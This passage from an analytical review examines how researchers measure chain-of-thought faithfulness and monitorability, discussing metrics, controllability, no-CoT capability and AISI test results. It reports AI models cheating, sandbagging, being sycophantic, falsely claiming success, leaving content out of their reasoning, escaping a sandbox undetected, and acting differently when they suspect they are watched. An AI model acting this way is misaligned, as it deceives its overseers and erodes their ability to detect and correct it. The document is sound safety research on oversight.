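A harder problem is that a model may have spare routes to an answer. If it can either recall the answer or calculate it, blocking one route changes nothing, even if the model normally uses both. Macar and colleagues point out that a model may also rewrite a deleted step a few sentences later, so researchers have to check for this. Unlearning weakens the content of one step in the model's parameters, but the model may still have another valid argument for the answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their score as a lower bound, since an unchanged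 answer could mean that the unlearning missed its target, that the model had another route, or that the CoT was unfaithful. Blocking several routes at once can reveal spare routes that researchers have thought of, but no control rules out one they have missed.

The remaining objection is that an intervention may simply damage the model. The usual comparison is to add a random vector of equal size, but this is a weak test because hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and a random direction is unlikely to line up with anything the model uses. A stricter test is to add a vector that represents a real but unrelated distinction, like the true-or-false vector in the tool-calling study.

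Another solution is to predict the new behaviour in advance. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) designs each intervention to lead to a specific answer and counts only changes to that answer, whereas earlier studies often measured any loss of performance. A damaged model will sometimes give the predicted answer by chance. On a question with four options, a random switch to one of the other three answers matches the prediction a third of the time, so the match rate has to be clearly higher than that. When the answer is a number the model has to calculate, chance matches are rare, and even a modest match rate is good evidence that the model used the altered information.

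## Generalising from a proxy to a whole model

An intervention can show that a model used its written reasoning on one kind of task. Developers and regulators usually need to know more broadly whether people can catch a model's misbehaviour by reading its chain of thought, and whether this will still work on the next generation of models. Nobody can test every task, so they generalise from a chosen set of tests, and lately also from quantities used as proxies for such tests.

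### Monitorability and its metric

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a model's actions, such as whether the model cheated. The monitor is usually another language model, so a score describes a pair of models. If a model reasons in French and the monitor knows no French, the score will be low even if the reasoning is complete. Their follow-up post, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), notes that monitorability doesn't require a complete chain of thought either, because a monitor can fill in steps it already knows.

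The g-mean² metric multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor flags (the true positive rate) by the share of negative cases that it does not flag (the true negative rate). Suppose a model cheats in 500 of 1,000 transcripts, and the monitor flags 400 of the cheating transcripts and 25 of the honest ones. The score is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flags transcripts by coin toss scores 0.25 on average, and one that flags everything scores 0.

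The score would still be 0.76 if the model cheated in only 10 of the 1,000 transcripts. Guan and colleagues chose the metric for this stability, because models differ in how often they misbehave, and that rate changes a monitor's accuracy even when the monitor is equally good at telling cheating from honest work. But the monitor would flag 8 dishonest transcripts and about 50 honest ones, so roughly six in seven alarms would be false. A high g-mean² therefore doesn't show that a monitor is practical where misbehaviour is rare. The metric also gives misses and false alarms equal weight. A monitor that catches half of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.45, and so does one that catches 90% and clears half, though a safety team might strongly prefer the second.

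To calculate either rate, researchers need to know what the model really did. The paper uses three kinds of test.

| Test | Example | How researchers establish the truth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-property | The model passes the tests for an impossible coding task | It must have tampered with something | Some attempts at misbehaviour fail, and their labels are ambiguous |
| Process | The model solves a physics problem that requires one of a few theorems | Experts list every known route to the answer | There are no clear negative cases, so the true negative rate is set to 1 |
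| Intervention | The model receives a hint | They compare its answers with and without the hint | Nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused |

For intervention tests, Guan and colleagues require only that the monitor flag as many cases as the hint must have caused. In their example, a model without the hint guesses among four options and picks the hinted one 25% of the time. When given the hint, the model follows it 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks the hinted option 85% of the time. The hint must have caused at least the 60-point increase, which is 71% of the hinted answers (60/85), but it actually caused 94% of them (80/85). A monitor that correctly flags 71% therefore gets a full score for sensitivity, although it misses a quarter of the answers that the hint produced. The problem shrinks when the model rarely picks the hinted option unaided, so they recommend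 open-ended questions over multiple choice.

### What an average score covers

OpenAI's suite has 13 evaluations across 24 environments. Most of the reasoning models tested were fairly monitorable, and a monitor given only the chain of thought did much better than one given only actions and answers.

A good average can hide low scores on particular tests, though. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the paper, reports very low monitorability on a test of sycophancy, in which the model judges who was at fault in a real-life dispute and may side with the user. In another test, the model cannot finish its task because tools fail or information is missing, and it sometimes claims success anyway. Guan and colleagues found cases where the CoT showed no sign of this lie, probably because it takes no planning. A good score on elaborate sabotage therefore doesn't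 imply a good score on simple lies. The average can also stay level while a model becomes harder to read on one subject. When Guan and colleagues deliberately penalised a model for writing about three topics, monitorability fell slightly in one of the 13 evaluations and did not fall in the others.

The comparison could include only models with a fully visible chain of thought, which excluded the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 series. The monitors were also OpenAI models, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have favoured the OpenAI models in the comparison if they write like the monitors.

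The same model is easier to monitor when it reasons for longer, so it has no single monitorability score, and a comparison between two generations of models can depend on the reasoning effort at which each was run. To separate size from capability, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold, gave them all the same reinforcement learning data, and compared them at equal capability. A small model at high effort was often easier to monitor than a large one at low effort, though slightly less capable. Comparing these models is much better than comparing unrelated products, but OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one fell well off the trend.

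The evidence on reinforcement learning comes from two large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability rose early in both and then stayed fairly steady, apart from a notable dip midway through the second, and it tended to follow CoT length. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested whether the early rise is general, using several model families and kinds of training data. They found that it depends strongly on the data, especially its diversity. They define monitorability as how faithfully and informatively the CoT reflects internal computation, which is not quite the same as OpenAI's definition, so the two sets of results are not about exactly the same property.

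### A fall that was noise

The score can rise or fall over time even when nothing about the CoT has changed. One of OpenAI's intervention tests checks for sandbagging, or getting questions wrong on purpose, by telling the model that it won't be deployed if it shows advanced knowledge of dangerous subjects. Late in one training run, the score on this test seemed to drop.

Guan and colleagues later traced the drop to sampling noise. The model had almost stopped sandbagging, so the warning had no effect on most problems. The test kept every problem where the target behaviour was more frequent with the warning than without it. With 30 answers per condition, about half of the problems with no real effect will show such an increase by chance. A monitor finds no evidence of sandbagging on these problems because there is none, but the metric counts this as a failure.

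The team corrects for this by dividing each problem's answers at random. In each condition, 18 answers decide whether the effect is clear enough to include the problem, and the other 12 supply the score. Without this split, the problems that passed would be those with lucky results, and the same luck would inflate the measured effect. The team reports a score only if at least 10% of the problems pass. From about step 600, fewer did, so there was no score to report and the apparent decline disappeared.

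This will matter more as models become better behaved. If a generation of models rarely misbehaves in tests, a monitor has few cases to detect, so the models' monitorability for misbehaviour may be unknown rather than low. OpenAI also uses tests that involve no misbehaviour, but says it is an open question how well these predict failures in real use.

### Controllability

Direct tests of monitorability need a behaviour to detect and a reliable label for it. Researchers therefore also track simpler quantities that might give early warning. One is controllability, a model's ability to control its chain of thought (CoT) in ways that would make it harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, measures controllability by whether the model follows a user's instructions about the form of its CoT.

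The test set has over 13,000 tasks. Each combines a problem from an established benchmark with one instruction, such as writing the CoT only in lower-case letters or adding a given word to every sentence. The score, which is the share of CoTs that comply, ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% across 13 reasoning models. The models had generally understood the instruction, since their CoTs often included a remark that they were breaking it, followed by more violations. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised compliance only slightly.

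Larger open-weight models complied somewhat more often, and models complied less when they reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning may lower compliance partly because it gives a model more chances to slip. If a model follows the instruction in 99% of its sentences, independently of one another, it will complete 50 sentences without a slip 61% of the time and 300 sentences only 5% of the time. The score would then fall with length even if the model's control over each sentence stayed the same. Reporting compliance per sentence as well would distinguish this effect from a real loss of control.

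The instructions also differ in how relevant they are to monitoring. A CoT in lower case is as easy to understand as any other, so a model could master that instruction without becoming harder to oversee. OpenAI calls the tasks practical proxies because the full range of realistic incentives to evade a monitor is hard to reproduce. Its ideal test would check whether models that naturally pursue misaligned goals can control their CoT to avoid detection. OpenAI also warns that low controllability does not guarantee high monitorability, because a CoT can become less informative without the model controlling it.

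### No-CoT capability and models that keep reasoning

Researchers often express no-CoT capability as a time horizon, which is how long a person would need to solve the hardest problems the model can manage without written reasoning. To estimate it, they usually fit a curve of the model's success rate against human solving time and find the time at which success falls to a chosen level. If a model solves 90% of five-minute problems and 50% of 40-minute problems, its horizon is five minutes at the 90% level and 40 minutes at the 50% level. AISI estimates a horizon of about 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, up from about 6 for earlier models, but this estimate is for mathematics problems and is based on how long a strong competition student would take.

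The measure is valid only if the model answers without reasoning in writing, and some models write out their reasoning even when told not to. In the study that proposed the Hidden CoT Detection Score, for example, Qwen3-4B Thinking did not follow an instruction to give only the answer. A researcher who looked only at the final answers would mistake the model's written reasoning for silent reasoning.

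The result also depends on how a study scores such cases. Suppose a model is told to answer 100 problems without written reasoning. It answers 60 immediately, 30 of them correctly, and reasons in writing about the other 40, getting 36 right. The no-CoT score is 66% if every answer counts, 30% if answers with written reasoning count as failures, and 50% if they are left out. Leaving them out could inflate the score, because the model may have ignored the instruction mainly on problems it found hard, which would make the remaining 60 easier than the full set.

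No-CoT scores can therefore mix capability with controllability. Another model that could solve just as much without writing, but always obeyed the instruction, would score perhaps 50% under the strictest rule instead of 30%. Part of an increase between model generations could therefore reflect better obedience, which readers can check if a study reports the share of answers containing forbidden reasoning.

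Researchers can prevent a model from writing out its reasoning, rather than rely on it to follow an instruction, by inserting an empty, finished CoT and allowing only enough tokens for an answer. However, this may put the model in an unfamiliar situation. The set-up can greatly affect the score, as the filler experiment with DeepSeek V3 showed, so a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

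### The November 2026 study

Pachocki and colleagues examined how four parts of a model's development affect the two proxies. Lower perplexity after pretraining, meaning better prediction of text, and some architectural changes improved no-CoT reasoning. Reinforcement learning and model-generated training data could increase controllability. The researchers call both proxies imperfect but conclude that together they indicate more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their CoT.

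The finding on reinforcement learning and OpenAI's March results can both be right, although they seem to conflict. In OpenAI's results, the controllability of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model fell by more than a factor of ten during such training. That model was trained on mathematics, where nothing rewards following instructions about style, while a commercial model's training may include many tasks that do. The first finding is also only that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, which allows for cases where it doesn't. Together, the results are a good reason to specify the data and the rewards when generalising about reinforcement learning.

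Neither proxy includes a monitor. Inferring from them that a monitor will catch less requires one assumption about how the model uses its abilities and another about what the monitor needs to see. OpenAI's direct measurements showed no material decline in models up to late 2025, but this doesn't contradict the November forecast, which concerns more capable models.

The forecast also assumes that developers won't act to change the trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a CoT for being informative about the model's output. This training improved monitorability in three models whose CoTs had been deliberately degraded, and it helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models with ordinary CoTs. If it works at the scale of the leading models, two generations of models with the same no-CoT capability could differ considerably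 in monitorability.

### Perplexity and silent reasoning

Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability that a model gives to the next token. If three successive tokens get probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A base model has finished pretraining but has had no further training.

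In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that base models with lower perplexity lead to finished models with higher no-CoT capability. The post calls this a strong correlation and also describes it causally, saying that improvements to perplexity "consistently lead to" greater no-CoT ability. It asks all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their models, as OpenAI has done, which suggests that few data points are public.

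With few models, even a strong correlation is imprecise. For six models and a correlation of 0.90, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.99. Models also differ in size, training data and release date. A regression with perplexity and these three controls has five coefficients, counting the constant, so six models would leave only one residual degree of freedom.

Controlling for release date alone would hardly help. Suppose that improvement in perplexity and no-CoT capability correlate at 0.90 with each other and at 0.95 with release date. The partial correlation is (0.90 − 0.9025) / 0.0975 ≈ −0.03, which suggests perplexity adds nothing. If the correlations with release date were 0.90 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.47. Six models are too few to distinguish 0.95 from 0.90, so the data would fit both conclusions.

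The controls also have different causal roles. A larger model usually predicts text better, and if it also has more layers, it can take more steps in a single forward pass. Size would then be a confounder, since it affects no-CoT capability by a route other than perplexity. But if a larger model reasons better without CoT only because it predicts text better, controlling for size discards legitimate evidence. The same question applies to training data, because more mathematics could improve both perplexity and no-CoT capability. Release date causes neither, but it stands in for everything developers have learned over time, including changes in later training.

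Perplexities of models from different developers may not be comparable. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage, and each needs 800 bits to encode it. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, they use 3.2 and 4 bits per token, and their perplexities are 9.2 and 16. Dividing the total bits by the number of characters instead of tokens makes the results comparable, provided that both models are tested on the same text and neither saw it in training.

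Developers can't change perplexity directly, so a causal claim about it must include how they would lower it. A useful experiment would compare models that reach the same perplexity in different ways, such as a large model trained on little data and a small one trained on a lot. Equal no-CoT scores would support the idea that perplexity is what matters, while a higher score for the deeper model would be evidence that architecture matters. OpenAI's family of models in the 2025 study comes close to this experiment, but depth, width and compute increased together.

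For forecasting, the cause of the link between perplexity and no-CoT capability matters less, because lower perplexity may still predict greater capability if developers keep improving their models in the same way. A change of architecture could break this pattern, though, and draganover expects such changes to raise no-CoT capability further at a given perplexity.

### From ability to behaviour

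A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out when allowed to. No-CoT tests prevent this, so they can't show what the model would do given the choice. "Chain of Thought Monitorability" (2025) distinguishes whether a model needs to write out its reasoning from whether it tends to, and no-CoT results are evidence only about the need.

Constantin reports that safety researchers believe GPT-6 Astra reasons less in visible text. This is a claim about what the model tends to do, and the 40-minute horizon is consistent with it but doesn't establish it. Better evidence would come from letting the model write freely on problems of known difficulty and checking whether the necessary steps appear, as OpenAI's process tests do. If steps were missing mainly on problems the model could also solve without a CoT, its ability to reason silently could plausibly explain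 the omissions. Even then, a monitor that already had the missing steps might lose no information.

The ability does establish that a harmless-looking CoT is weaker reassurance on tasks the model can do without writing out its reasoning. A model with a 6-minute horizon would probably have needed written reasoning for a plan that requires 20 minutes of human thought, while one with a 40-minute horizon might not. This assumes that planning and competition mathematics are similarly hard to do without written reasoning, which the mathematics tests don't show.

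The share of tasks that still require a CoT also depends on what the model can do with one. Suppose one generation can solve 6-minute problems silently and two-hour problems with a CoT, and the next can solve 40-minute problems silently and 20-hour problems with a CoT. Silent capability has grown nearly sevenfold, but the longest problems the model can solve with a CoT are now 30 times as long as the longest it can solve silently, up from 20 times. Written reasoning could remain necessary for the most ambitious tasks even as the model does more of the moderately difficult ones without it. Readers can't tell whether this is happening if a developer publishes only the no-CoT figure.

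### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release, and its evidence covers several properties. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their chain of thought when asked, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. All these models had explicit instructions to leave the content out, and AISI gives no figure for how often anything similar happens in ordinary use.

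AISI had models try to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions. In the weakest simulated sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all runs, which the 45% figure excludes, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs (0.45 × 0.36). The 45% therefore measures how well the model evades this monitor when it tries, not how often it did so in the whole test. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

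This monitor never read the CoT, so the result can't show that CoT monitoring has become less effective. It shows what oversight might be like without a useful CoT, which makes losing it a more serious concern.

Outsiders can't easily check such trends. Davies and Bearman propose four indicators for developers to publish: how natural the CoT is, how faithful it is, how much misbehaviour a monitor detects, and how much the CoT adds to that detection. In their audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, no company disclosed all four.

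### Written and unwritten suspicion

AISI also found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. As worded, this counts cases in which the model raised the possibility, whether or not it concluded that it was being tested or acted on that conclusion. A response that said "This could be a test, but I'll treat it as real" would count. Any such rate also depends on how the judge distinguishes a passing remark from a suspicion.

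The 96% figure is strong evidence that the model often mentioned the possibility of a test. To find out whether it can recognise tests, researchers would also need to know how often it mentions this possibility in real use. If it did so in 5% of ordinary conversations, its remarks would distinguish tests from real use very well, with a g-mean² of 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.91. If it did so in 90%, the score would be only 0.96 × 0.10 ≈ 0.10, and the remarks would be closer to a habit than to recognition.

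In the remaining 4% of cases, the model may have recognised the test without saying so. For the same reason, a future decline would be hard to interpret. If the next model raised the possibility of a test in only 20% of cases, it might be worse at recognising tests, the tests might have become more realistic, or the model might no longer put the thought into words. A greater ability to reason without a chain of thought would make the last explanation more plausible but wouldn't show that it is true. Two earlier Claude models showed how this can happen, when unprompted remarks about evaluation became rarer even though the models recognised tests more often when asked directly.

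A written suspicion also does not show that the model behaved differently because of it. This is possible, since AISI found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether they are monitored. Comparing transcripts with and without a remark would be a poor test, because when 96% of transcripts contain one, only eight in a set of 200 do not, and those eight scenarios may be unusual in other ways. Researchers can instead vary how artificial the same scenario looks, or resample from the point just before the remark, and compare what the model does next. Until they do, good behaviour in this evaluation is mainly evidence of how the model behaves when it thinks it might be watched.
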